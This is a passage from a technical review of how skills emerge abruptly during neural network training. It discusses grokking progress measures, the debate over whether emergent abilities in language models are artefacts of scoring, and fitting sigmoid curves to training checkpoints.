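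The team then tracked the gap over ten training runs of a network with a single sine-shaped unit, computing it exactly by checking every possible string. The gap was positive at the start of each run and tended to grow during training, although loss and accuracy showed no progress for much of that time. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that the theory explains the initial gap but not its growth. Computing the gap also requires knowing the hidden positions, so researchers can use it to study a plateau only on a task they have already solved.

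Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, first had to find the solution inside a trained network. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, using 30 per cent of all possible pairs. The network grokked, doing well on the remaining pairs only after around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set).

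The team analysed the trained network and found that it places each number on a circle and adds angles. With frequency *k*, the number *a* becomes the angle 2π*ka*/113. A full turn returns to the start, so sums with the same remainder after division by 113 land on the same point. The network uses five frequencies, each producing a wave across the possible answers. The waves all peak at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere. Removing these frequencies from the output reduced performance to chance, whereas removing the other 95 per cent slightly improved it.

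Two measures can be applied to earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies are kept in the output, so it falls as the network learns to add angles. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed from the output, and it rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers.

| Epochs | Ordinary loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
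|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | falls on training pairs, stays high on new ones | stays high | falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | flat on both | starts to fall | rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly on new pairs | keeps falling | levels off |

The network had therefore largely built its method for adding angles before its answers to new pairs improved. The sudden improvement came when weight decay, a constant pressure towards smaller weights, removed the memorised answers. The evidence for this hidden progress is strong because the team tested what the key frequencies do by removing them. But computing either measure at epoch 5,000 would have required knowing which frequencies the network would end up using. Nanda and colleagues also say they have no general way to predict when the transition will come.

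This limitation is common. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, researchers typically derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints, and they have demonstrated this most completely for grokking.

### Measures that need less

Some quantities that change during a plateau can be measured without knowing the solution. Barak and colleagues measured the largest change in any single weight since the start of training. Random batches push each weight back and forth, and the sum of these pushes grows only as the square root of the number of steps, while a consistent push adds up in proportion to the number of steps. If the random pushes are 20 times as large as the consistent one, the consistent part overtakes them after about 400 steps. In the parity networks, the largest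 change grew clearly faster than random pushes could explain while the loss was still flat. It also distinguished these runs from training on pure noise. This measure indicates that the network is learning, but not what it is learning. Barak and colleagues did not try to describe how the measure changes over time, which a forecast would require.

Nanda and colleagues also recorded the sum of the squared weights. It fell smoothly while the network was learning to add angles and more sharply when performance on new pairs improved. But weight decay pushes this sum down whether or not the network is learning anything useful, so a fall alone is weak evidence of a skill forming.

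Another approach is to check whether a network already has a skill that ordinary tests miss. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles. They then tested whether the models could draw a small blue circle, a combination they had never seen. With an ordinary prompt, some of the five runs succeeded almost every time after about 8,000 training steps, and the others never learned to.

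The team then gave the same checkpoints a more extreme version of the colour "blue" than any in the training data. Separately, they added the component for "blue" to the model's internal activations. Both interventions produced small blue circles in all five runs from about step 6,000. In the runs that eventually succeeded with ordinary prompts, copying the part that processes prompts from the final checkpoint into an earlier one also worked from about the same step. The models could therefore already draw the combination but still had to learn to connect the prompt to that ability.

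Researchers can use these tests without knowing how the model draws a circle, but they must know which skill they are looking for and have a way to prompt for it and recognise success. In the runs that later succeeded with ordinary prompts, the tests detected the skill about 2,000 steps earlier. In the other runs, they revealed an ability that ordinary prompts never brought out. The same happened with photographs of faces, where a model never drew women with hats from ordinary prompts in two million steps, although an intervention on its activations began to work after about 500,000.

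But the hidden ability appeared suddenly, and neither intervention worked before then. Park and colleagues contrast this with the gradual progress that researchers had found in grokking. Park and colleagues' interventions detect an earlier sudden rise, which would itself be hard to predict.

Researchers may not even need to name a skill to detect that a model is learning it. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for abrupt learning that is hidden in the average loss. They trained a transformer with nine million parameters to add three-digit numbers and tracked the loss separately for each of 5,000 output digits. They also divided every change in loss among many directions in weight space. Each direction's share is roughly the slope of the loss along it times the distance the weights moved along it, with a correction for curvature.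 They then grouped digits whose losses changed at similar times along the same direction.

Grouping by the ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions, such as hundreds and thousands, but did not isolate the skill of carrying a 1 from the previous column. In the best group, only 51 per cent of the digits involved a carry, compared with 97 per cent when the loss was split by direction. The steepest acceleration came after step 1,000, when the average loss was already flat, in 36 per cent of the groups from the split curves and in none of the groups from the ordinary curves.

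The first figure describes only the best group, and the second counts groups by when they accelerated, which does not show that the change was abrupt. Still, the method identified carrying without being given any information about it. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, it also found groups that matched grammatical patterns, including the use of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. However, Kangaslahti and colleagues chose their directions from checkpoints across the whole run and discarded directions along which the loss had not fallen by the end. Their method can therefore find a breakthrough hidden by the average, but only after it has happened.

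### Predicting a takeoff in advance

Some evidence suggests that the timing of a takeoff is predictable in principle. Barak and colleagues ran a million trials of parity training and found none that succeeded much earlier than the median. In a random search, about 7 per cent of runs would finish in less than a tenth of the median time. When the researchers restarted training from the same initial weights with different examples, the networks learned at similar times. So most of the variation came from the starting weights, which can be inspected before training begins. On small tasks, the number of steps also followed a regular pattern, growing roughly as a power of the string length, with a larger exponent for more hidden bits. But the exponent increased for longer strings, so extrapolating from short strings would predict the takeoff too early.

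Finetuning, or training a model further on examples of one task, can measure how much more ordinary training a skill needs before it appears, without looking inside the model. In the product model, finetuning raises the skill's frequency from *p* to 1. Every factor then follows the same path as before but 1/*p* times as fast, however many factors there are and wherever they start. Reaching half strength therefore takes *p* times as many steps with finetuning as with ordinary training.

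Suppose a tenth of the training examples require a skill. A copy of the model finetuned from step 1,000 needs 200 steps to reach half strength, and a copy from step 1,200 needs 180. The number of finetuning steps needed falls by 20 for every 200 steps of ordinary training, so it will reach zero at step 3,000. This forecast avoids the error from extra factors and requires only examples with correct answers, not the skill function. But it is calculated from the toy model and assumes plain gradient descent at an unchanged learning rate. A real network might also learn the task during finetuning in a way that ordinary training would not.

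Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tested a related idea on language models, using checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, a family of open models, with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They used four benchmarks, which covered exam questions, school mathematics, common sense and grammar. When given only a few worked examples in the prompt, weak models scored no better than chance on each benchmark, and accuracy began to rise once a model's general language loss fell below a threshold. Finetuning on the task moved this threshold towards weaker models, and more finetuning data moved it further.

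To make a prediction, the team finetuned 3-billion-parameter checkpoints on different amounts of data, *D*, and fitted the threshold with the formula

*E* = *k*(log *D*)^α + *C*

where *k*, α and *C* are fitted constants. They then reduced *D* to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, which gives the threshold for a model without finetuning. The predictions were within 0.1 nats of the true threshold on all four benchmarks, and often much closer (a nat is a unit of loss). For a model with a loss of about 2 nats, an error of 0.1 is 5 per cent. That is nearly as much as the loss fell when the number of parameters doubled in the Pythia models that Michaud and colleagues measured, so the larger errors are not negligible. In some cases, the method worked with models that had used only a quarter of the compute needed to reach the threshold.

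Of the studies described here, this one comes closest to forecasting a takeoff. The method uses only models that still perform at chance without finetuning, and it makes a numerical prediction that can be wrong. But Snell and colleagues chose benchmarks on which larger open models had already succeeded, so that they could check the predictions. Predicting results withheld from the fit is a weaker test than publishing a prediction for a model that nobody has trained yet. The method also predicts the language loss at which the takeoff happens, so predicting a date or step number requires a second forecast of how fast that loss will fall.

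In 2026, Liu and colleagues tried a different kind of prediction. Some of their 91 tasks combine two simpler ones, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals. They predicted each combined task's accuracy throughout training from the accuracy curves of tasks that produced similar internal activations, without using the combined task's own scores. The predictions accounted for 68 to 84 per cent of the variation on average, depending on the model. However, each predicted point uses the other tasks' scores at the same moment in training, so the method fills in a missing curve and does not forecast later accuracy. The activations also come only from prompts that a model answered correctly, so some model must already have at least part of the skill before the method can be applied.

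## Abrupt learning or an abrupt measure

All these forecasts assume that skills really appear abruptly. Some researchers dispute this for language models, arguing that the jumps come from how people score the answers.

The dispute began with comparisons between models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. In one example, a set of problems in three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero below 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so below 68 billion. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280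 billion did much better.

The arithmetic problems come from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tasks released in 2022. Wei and colleagues sorted 210 of its tasks by hand and listed 67 on which performance stayed near chance up to some scale and then rose well above chance. They found no clear pattern in which kinds of task behaved this way. Failure at one model size also did not reliably predict failure at a larger one. When GPT-3 failed a test of word meanings, its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. PaLM, a model of the same general type with 540 billion parameters, later passed the test.

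### All-or-nothing scores

Many of these tasks use exact match, which gives credit only if every token of the answer is right. Suppose an answer has five tokens and a model gets each one right independently with probability *q*. The model's exact-match score is then *q*⁵. The table compares this score with two measures that give partial credit. One is the expected number of wrong tokens, and the other is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer.

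| *q* | Exact match | Wrong tokens | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001% | 4.5 | 11.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the rows were five models of increasing size, each would get one more token right than the last. Exact-match accuracy would barely change across the first three models and then rise by 42 points between the last two. On a test of 1,000 questions, the second model would answer about two correctly, and the first would almost certainly answer none correctly.

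In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that this arithmetic accounts for many of the reported jumps. In their model, the loss per token falls smoothly as a power law in the number of parameters, so *q*, the probability of getting each token right, rises smoothly. The exact-match score for *L* tokens is then about *q*^*L*. This formula treats errors on different tokens as independent, which they admit is not true of real errors, but it makes predictions that they could test.

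"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested four GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Exact-match accuracy jumped with model size for answers of four or five digits. Rescoring the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct an answer, showed a smooth improvement instead. With a larger set of test questions, even the smallest model beat chance on exact match, and scores fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as *q*^*L* predicts.

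The team's evidence from BIG-bench is more mixed. Over 92 per cent of the abilities that Wei had labelled emergent appeared under two of the 39 scores, exact match and multiple-choice grade. The multiple-choice grade gives one point if the right option has the highest probability. The 92 per cent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-bench tasks use those two scores. In a more direct test on LaMDA's published outputs, jumps under the multiple-choice grade disappeared when the team switched to the Brier score, the squared error of the model's probabilities. The team also created jumps on purpose in small image-compressing networks. The average error fell smoothly with network size, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose sharply.

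The argument works best for long answers. In multiple-choice grading, a small change in probability can earn a full point on one question, but this happens at different model sizes for different questions, so averaging over many questions should smooth out much of the effect.

Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact match could hide gradual progress, but they doubted that this fully explained the jumps. On three BIG-bench tasks, performance still jumped under metrics that give partial credit, including BLEU and ROUGE, which count overlapping words and phrases. Schaeffer and colleagues' simulations weaken this evidence by showing that BLEU and one version of ROUGE also change sharply when the error per token changes only slightly.

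Schaeffer put the conclusion more strongly to Stanford's AI institute, HAI: "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric." The paper claims only that some reported abilities appear to be mirages, and it explicitly does not rule out emergent abilities in language models.

### Two meanings of "multiplicative"

The scoring argument and the product model both rely on multiplication. The product model multiplies parameters, which makes the learning itself slow at first and then fast. Exact match in effect multiplies success rates after the model has produced its answers. Rescoring can undo this multiplication, since the fifth root of *q*⁵ is *q*, but it cannot make a skill in the product model finish growing earlier.

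Okawa, Lubana and colleagues studied products of success rates in diffusion models in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023). Their images showed circles or triangles, red or blue, large or small, and the training set contained only four of the eight combinations. They then tested whether a model could generate a small blue triangle, which differed from every training combination in at least two properties. Three classifiers estimated the probabilities that the shape, colour and size were right, and the score was the product of these probabilities.

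This score rose suddenly late in training, but a score that added the three probabilities rose smoothly. Okawa and colleagues call the smooth score deceptive, because a small red triangle is of little use to someone who asked for a small blue one. Schaeffer and colleagues prefer smooth scores for forecasting, but they accept that the best score may depend on what people want from a model.

However, the product explains only part of this jump. Rough shapes and sizes appeared by the fourth epoch, but the model kept drawing in red, the most common colour in its training images, and learned to make small triangles blue only around the fortieth. Once the probabilities of the right shape and size are close to 1, the product roughly equals the probability of the right colour, so the score could rise suddenly only if that probability did too. The product hides the earlier progress on shape and size,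 but it doesn't explain why the model learned the right colour so late.

Okawa and colleagues also offer a toy formula. If a model has a chance *p* of learning each of *n* separate abilities at every step, the probability that it has learned all of them by step *t* is

(1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.01, this reaches one half at step 69 for a single ability, step 204 for five and step 269 for ten. A single ability has no plateau because it follows the same kind of curve as the one-parameter model. The plateau for five abilities comes entirely from requiring all five at once.

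Both kinds of multiplication can occur together. If we treat *R*/*S* for the skill in the 345-step example as the probability that each token is right, the exact-match score for a five-token answer is the sigmoid raised to the fifth power. The table compares this score with the same skill scored on one token, and with the one-parameter model.

| Learning | Tokens required | Steps to 5% | Steps to 50% | Steps from 10% to 90% |
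|---|---|---|---|---|
| One parameter | 1 | 5 | 69 | 220 |
| One parameter | 5 | 80 | 204 | 287 |
| Product of two | 1 | 198 | 345 | 220 |
| Product of two | 5 | 355 | 441 | 166 |

When both apply, the score stays below 5 per cent until the skill is more than half learned, and then rises faster than in any other row. Most of the delay comes from the parameters. Scoring one token instead of five would make the halfway point about 95 steps earlier, while replacing the product with a single parameter would make it about 236 steps earlier. With a longer answer, a larger share of the delay would come from the score.

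Products of success rates also affect evidence about the order in which models learn. Liu and colleagues scored all 91 of their tasks, 38 of which chain simpler tasks together, by exact match. The chained tasks mostly passed a fixed accuracy threshold after their parts did. But if a model gets each of two steps right 85 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets both right only 72 per cent of the time. With a threshold of 80 per cent, the chained task would pass later than its parts even if combining them required no further learning.

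### Model size, training time and the choice of axis

Schaeffer and colleagues' evidence on language models compares finished models of different sizes, whereas the product model's plateau occurs while a single model trains. Even if the score caused every jump between sizes, the plateau over training time would still need an explanation. The scoring argument also applies to training time, because exact match on a series of checkpoints gives *q*⁵ instead of *q*. But it doesn't apply to Nam and colleagues' measurements, which use continuous skill strength, and the product model predicts a plateau in the loss too.

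Graphs of model size usually have a logarithmic axis, on which each factor of ten has the same width. This can make steady growth look sudden. The four GPT-3 models had 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. Suppose a score were proportional to the number of parameters and reached 100 per cent for the largest model. The other three would score 0.2, 0.7 and 3.8 per cent. The four points would lie on a straight line on a linear axis, but on a logarithmic axis they would look like a long plateau followed by a jump. The graph also couldn't show where the rise happened, because there is no model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters.

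Training time has the same problem. A one-parameter skill that closes 1 per cent of the remaining gap at each step reaches 1 per cent strength at step 1, 10 per cent at step 10, 63 per cent at step 100 and almost 100 per cent at step 1,000. On a logarithmic axis this looks like a sigmoid, although the skill grows fastest at the first step. The product model's plateau, by contrast, appears on both linear and logarithmic axes.

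The choice of axis also affects how abrupt learning looks under the size formula. In Nam and colleagues' networks, the formula predicts that each skill grows linearly as the network gains four hidden units. The second skill grows between four and eight units, and the fifth between 16 and 20. On a logarithmic axis, the second rise spans a factor of 2 and the fifth only a factor of 1.25, so rarer skills seem to appear more abruptly.

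### Thresholds under continuous scores

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave the main reply to Schaeffer and colleagues in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They plotted performance against pre-training loss, a model's average error in predicting text, instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to three trillion tokens and tested checkpoints on 12 benchmarks. Checkpoints with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. A small model trained for longer can therefore match a large one trained for less time, which connects comparisons across model sizes with comparisons across training time.

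On eight benchmarks, performance improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exams, and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese), it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. An unfamiliar question format probably does not explain the delay on the exams, because performance on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start.

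Du and colleagues then rescored the two exam benchmarks with continuous measures. The probability assigned to the right option also stayed at chance until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this improvement is not evidence that the models knew the answers. If each of four options is correct equally often, a model that always assigns 100 per cent to option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that assigns 25 per cent to every option scores 0.75 (lower is better). A model can therefore halve its Brier score by spreading its probability evenly, without using any information from the questions. The score remained worse than 0.75 throughout the early improvement.

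Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA tasks on which Schaeffer and colleagues saw the jumps disappear. If the published Brier scores are divided by the number of options, as they suspect, guessing would score 0.25 on two of the four tasks, 0.1875 on the third and 0.16 on the fourth. Only the largest model did better than guessing. The same smooth curves then suggest that the smaller models hadn't learned the tasks. This seems the better interpretation of how much the models had learned about the answers, although it depends on a guess about how the scores were calculated.

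In Du and colleagues' results, performance climbs gradually once the loss passes the threshold, so the curves bend but do not jump. Loss also falls more slowly as training goes on, so the same climb would look gentler on a graph of training steps. They used continuous scores only for the two exam benchmarks, and MMLU is an average over 57 subjects. The threshold of 2.2 is not general, because the loss depends on the training text and on how the model divides it into tokens.

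Later commentary has not settled the matter. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists thought Schaeffer and colleagues had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) contrasts the two papers and takes Du and colleagues' threshold as a sign that the sharpness is not solely an artefact of the score.

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that how a model is scored can by itself produce jumps like the published ones, and that it accounts for much of the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic. Du and colleagues showed that on two exam benchmarks, models gained no measurable ability to pick the right option until their general loss was low enough. Neither result shows how the skill grew inside the network, so neither is direct evidence for or against the product model.

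### A test in four steps

Anyone with access to a model's probabilities can check which explanation fits a particular jump:

1. Score the skill with a continuous measure that compares the right answer with the alternatives. Mark the score that a model would get by knowing only what an answer looks like. For a five-digit number, guessing each digit at random gives the first row of the *q*⁵ table, a cross-entropy of 11.5.
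2. Plot the result on both a linear and a logarithmic axis, with enough models or checkpoints to cover the rise itself.
3. Separate the single skills, because an average can hide several jumps that happen at different times.
4. Follow one training run and check whether the loss on that skill has a plateau before it falls.

If the continuous measure moves steadily away from the guessing level while exact match stays near zero, the jump comes from the exact-match scoring. If the loss on a single skill, plotted on a linear time axis, stays flat and then drops, the learning itself is abrupt. Such a curve would be consistent with the product model, but a long search for the right function could also produce it.

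In the LaMDA arithmetic results published by Wei and colleagues, exact match was close to zero for models with up to about 27 billion parameters, but cross-entropy was already improving. At least part of the jump in exact match therefore comes from the metric. The early improvement may not be progress in arithmetic, though, since a model can also lower its cross-entropy just by learning to answer with digits.

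Cross-entropy also began to fall faster at about the size where exact match took off, which could be a sign of abrupt learning. This bend is hard to interpret on a logarithmic axis. The step from LaMDA's 29-billion-parameter model to its 69-billion one added about six times as much training compute as the step before it. On a linear axis, the curve would get steeper only if the loss also fell more than about six times as far as in the previous step. The larger model was also trained on 292 billion tokens, compared with 132 billion for the smaller one, so its extra parameters may not be the cause of the faster fall.

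The third step is only partly possible, because the task combines addition, subtraction and multiplication. The fourth would need checkpoints from a single LaMDA model, and the comparison includes only one finished model of each size. The published results show that exact match exaggerated the jump, but not whether any LaMDA model learned arithmetic abruptly. The counting prompt in the Pythia models is a better candidate, because it tests one narrow skill with a continuous probability over a single training run. However, the checkpoints are too far apart to show the shape of the rise.

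## Fitting sigmoid curves to language-model checkpoints

Researchers usually fit a sigmoid to a real language model's scores at successive checkpoints to find when a skill rises and how steeply. The fitted curve is normally a sigmoid in the logarithm of training time, whereas the product model predicts a sigmoid in training time itself, so a close fit is not by itself evidence for the product model.

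### The procedure

The first step is to choose a measure that works at every checkpoint. It could be accuracy on a set of questions, or surprisal, which is the cross-entropy for a single word, measured in bits (base-2 logarithms). The next step is to score every checkpoint on the same test items and plot the scores against *x*, the logarithm of the number of training tokens. A computer then searches for the four numbers that bring this curve closest to the points:

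*y* = *F* + (*C* − *F*)/(1 + e^(−β(*x* − *x*₀)))

*F* is the floor, the score before the skill appears, and *C* is the ceiling. The midpoint *x*₀ is where the score is halfway between them, and the slope β sets how steep the rise is. The closest curve is usually the one with the smallest average squared error. If the floor is known in advance, such as 50 per cent on questions with two options, fixing it is better than fitting it, because estimating each free parameter requires data.

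The last step is to fit different curves to the same points and compare them. Sensible candidates include a straight line in *x*, the one-parameter model's exponential and the product model's sigmoid. A curve with more free parameters will tend to fit better whether or not it is right, so it is fairer to compare them on checkpoints left out of the fit.

Using the logarithm of training tokens is mostly a practical choice, because the first billion tokens of a trillion-token run would take up only a thousandth of a linear axis.

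### Two different sigmoids

Let *t* be training time, *t*ₘ the time at half strength, and *A* = ln(*S*/*R*₀ − 1). With the floor at 0, the ceiling at 1 and natural logarithms, the two curves are:

Sigmoid in log time: 1/(1 + (*t*ₘ/*t*)^β)

Product model: 1/(1 + e^(−*A*(*t*/*t*ₘ − 1)))

The two curves have the same steepness at the midpoint if β = *A*. A log-time fit to a skill that followed the product model would therefore give a slope of roughly ln(*S*/*R*₀), which is 9.2 when *S*/*R*₀ is 10,000.

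Away from the midpoint, the product model's skill curve and the log-time sigmoid with β = 9.2 differ by at most 2.5 percentage points. At half the midpoint time, for example, the product model's skill is at 1 per cent and the sigmoid is at 0.17 per cent. An accuracy score based on 1,000 questions has a standard error of up to 1.6 points, so a good fit to one skill is little evidence for one curve over the other.

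The width of the rise is more informative. The product model reaches 10 per cent when *A*(*t*/*t*ₘ − 1) equals −ln 9, or about −2.2, and 90 per cent when it equals +2.2. Dividing the second time by the first gives

*t*₉₀/*t*₁₀ = (*A* + 2.2)/(*A* − 2.2)

For *S*/*R*₀ = 10,000 this ratio is about 1.6. It doesn't depend on the skill's frequency, the learning rate or the calibration constant, because each of these multiplies both times by the same number. A rarer skill's curve is therefore further right on a log-time axis, but no wider. In a log-time sigmoid the ratio is 81^(1/β), which can be any number above 1. Fitting that sigmoid to several skills tests the product model, because skills with the same *S*/*R*₀ should all have the same slope β.

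The table gives the ratio for several of the earlier models, with the slope that a log-time sigmoid would need to match it.

| How the skill grows | *t*₉₀/*t*₁₀ | Matching slope |
|---|---|---|
| One parameter, starting from zero | 22 | 1.4 |
| Two equal factors, *S*/*R*₀ = 100 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Two equal factors, *S*/*R*₀ = 10,000 | 1.6 | 9.0 |
| Two equal factors, *S*/*R*₀ = 1,000,000 | 1.4 | 14 |
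| Three equal factors of 0.01, *S* = 1 | 1.02 | about 200 |
| Search, then growth (Ren and colleagues' model, 1,000 inputs) | 1.01 | about 500 |

On a log axis, only its great width distinguishes the one-parameter curve from the others.

The formula can also be used to infer a skill's initial strength from its learning curve. If a skill takes ten times as many tokens to reach 90 per cent as to reach 10 per cent, its initial strength in the two-factor model must be about 6 per cent of *S*, which should be visible before training starts. If the skill starts much lower than that, either the equal-factor model is wrong for it or the curve mixes several skills.

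Language models violate some of the test's assumptions. The test assumes equal factors, and unequal ones widen the curve towards 22, the value for one parameter. It also assumes a constant learning rate, but the Pythia models' learning rate warms up and then falls along a cosine curve, as *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) describes. A falling learning rate stretches rises that occur late in training. In the product model, replacing the number of steps with the sum of the learning rates so far corrects for this.

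The optimiser is harder to correct for. If every factor grew by a fixed amount per step, as it roughly does under Adam without noise, two factors starting at 0.01 would give a ratio of about 3 instead of 1.6. Frequency would still have no effect on the width. Equal widths would therefore support the idea that frequency only rescales time, but they wouldn't show that the product model is correct.

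### Fits to words and grammar

The most detailed sigmoid fits come from research on vocabulary. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) studied when models learn the words on a standard checklist for young children. They trained four language models with 37 to 109 million parameters, including versions of GPT-2 and BERT, for a million steps each. For each of 611 words, they averaged the surprisal over up to 512 occurrences at each of 208 checkpoints, then fitted a sigmoid to these averages against the base-10 logarithm of the training step.

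They didn't use the sigmoid's own midpoint as the moment of learning because the fit can put it at an implausible point. For the word "for", the fitted curve had its midpoint at 10^(−9.6) steps, less than a billionth of the first step. Its upper limit was 156,753.5 bits, whereas a model that guesses at random among its 30,000 or so tokens has a surprisal of 14.9 bits. The lowest surprisal the model reached on this word was 4.4 bits.

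The fit failed because the data covered only one tail of the sigmoid. In that tail the curve is nearly exponential, so doubling its height has almost the same effect as shifting its midpoint by (ln 2)/β, and the two can change together without limit while barely affecting the fit. Chang and Bergen instead defined the point at which a model learned a word as where the fitted curve crossed halfway between the surprisal of random guessing and the lowest surprisal reached. With this definition, a word's frequency alone accounted for 91 to 94 per cent of the variation in when the models learned it, compared with about 1 per cent for children.

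Part of that link may come from how learning was measured. The models first learned how common each word is and only later how to use its context. A model that uses only word frequencies assigns a surprisal of 6.6 bits to a word that makes up 1 per cent of the text. The halfway point for the word "for" is about 9.7 bits, so a word that common could count as learned before the model had used any context. The surprisal of rare words such as "lollipop" first rose towards a level worse than random guessing, as the model learned that they hardly ever occur, and then fell, which a sigmoid cannot fit because it moves in only one direction.

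In a follow-up study, *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained five GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters and followed a million single tokens, each in its own context, through 222 checkpoints. Many of these curves had peaks and dips that averaging over a word's occurrences had hidden. They therefore replaced the sigmoid with a flexible curve of 25 linear pieces, which assumes no particular shape.

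A token's curve in one run typically matched the same token's curve in another run more closely than it matched 99.93 per cent of that run's other curves. Since the runs differed in their starting weights and the order of their data, the sudden peaks and dips must reflect something systematic about the state the models had reached. Chang and colleagues suggest that some things can be learned only after others. The basic product model excludes this dependence by giving each skill its own equation.

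Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026), in *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*, fitted the full four-parameter sigmoid to grammar performance. Activity inside a language model can partly predict brain scans of people listening to the same text, and during training the predictions improve more for the left half of the brain than for the right. They wanted to know which ability the model gains as this left-right difference grows.

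They tested ten checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model, from about 1 billion to 4 trillion training tokens. One test was BLiMP, which has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Grammatical competence rose at around 10 billion tokens, together with the left-right difference. The model also began to write well-formed text between 5 and 13 billion tokens. Performance on arithmetic, school science questions and common-sense reasoning did not follow the same course. The pattern was similar in two Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

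To compare the OLMo-2 curves, Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier plotted each curve's fitted midpoint on the horizontal axis and its slope on the vertical axis, then measured the distances between the points. Single skills that obeyed the product model with the same *S*/*R*₀ would lie on a horizontal line. The distances need caution because they combine a difference in log tokens with a difference in slope. Changing from natural to base-10 logarithms shrinks the difference in log tokens and enlarges the difference in slope, so it could change which test appears closest. The timing of the grammar scores doesn't depend on the choice of logarithm.

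### Accuracy is not skill strength

The log-width test applies to *R*, but most published curves show accuracy. In the basic product model, the output for a parity question has the right sign as soon as *R* is above zero. Accuracy would therefore be 100 per cent at the first step, while *R* was still on its plateau.

Now suppose the parts of the output unrelated to the skill act as random noise with a standard deviation of a tenth of *S*, and *S*/*R*₀ is 10,000. Accuracy then starts near 50 per cent and reaches 95 per cent when the skill has only 16 per cent of its target strength. It passes 75 per cent, the midpoint of its rise, after about 71 per cent of the time *R* takes to reach half of *S*. Exact-match scoring instead shifts the curve later and narrows it. For a five-token answer, with *R*/*S* as the chance of getting each token right, the ratio falls from 1.6 to 1.3.

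Even continuous measures of the same word can give different learning times. Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025), in *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, point out that surprisal on a word's real occurrences doesn't show whether a model also expects the word where it doesn't belong. They compared nine measures on small GPT-2 models, and most pairs gave weakly or negatively correlated learning times. In the models with the most training data, word frequency explained 61 per cent of the variation in learning times under the usual surprisal measure, but 6 per cent under surprisal in contexts where the word doesn't belong.

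Ficarra and colleagues also object to fitting sigmoids when the true form of the curve is unknown. They smoothed their curves with a moving average and called a word learned once its score stopped changing much. This method doesn't assume a shape, but it finds when learning ends, and some of their measures often failed to settle. The product model does predict a shape, so a fitted sigmoid is still useful for it as long as the measure is close to skill strength.

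### Too few checkpoints in the rise

A slope can be estimated only from scores taken during the rise. The table shows how many checkpoints fall between 10 and 90 per cent for a two-factor skill with *S*/*R*₀ = 10,000.

| Step at half strength | Pythia | Chang and Bergen | Chang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 3 | about 4 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 7 | about 14 |
| 100,000 | 47 | 26 | about 19 |

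Pythia's evenly spaced checkpoints give plenty of detail late in training but almost none around step 1,000, when much of the early learning happens. Chang and colleagues steadily increased the gap between checkpoints from 100 steps to 25,000, which spreads the checkpoints more evenly over a log axis.

The ten OLMo-2 checkpoints are much sparser, each with roughly two and a half times as many tokens as the one before. A rise with a ratio of 1.6 would fall entirely between two checkpoints about half the time. Any sufficiently steep curve would then fit equally well, so the data would give only a lower limit on the slope. The improvement in written text between 5 and 13 billion tokens spans about one gap between checkpoints. These fits can date a rise to within a factor of two or three but can't test its width.

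Testing takes compute, which can further limit the number of data points. Van der Wal and colleagues measured accuracy only at steps 1,000, 3,000 and 13,000 in the period when the models improved most. Liu and colleagues tested about 20 checkpoints over the first trillion tokens. Because many of the accuracy curves were noisy or irregular, they recorded the first checkpoint above a fixed accuracy instead of fitting sigmoids. This method shows the order in which skills emerge but not the slopes of their curves.

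### Different runs and falling scores

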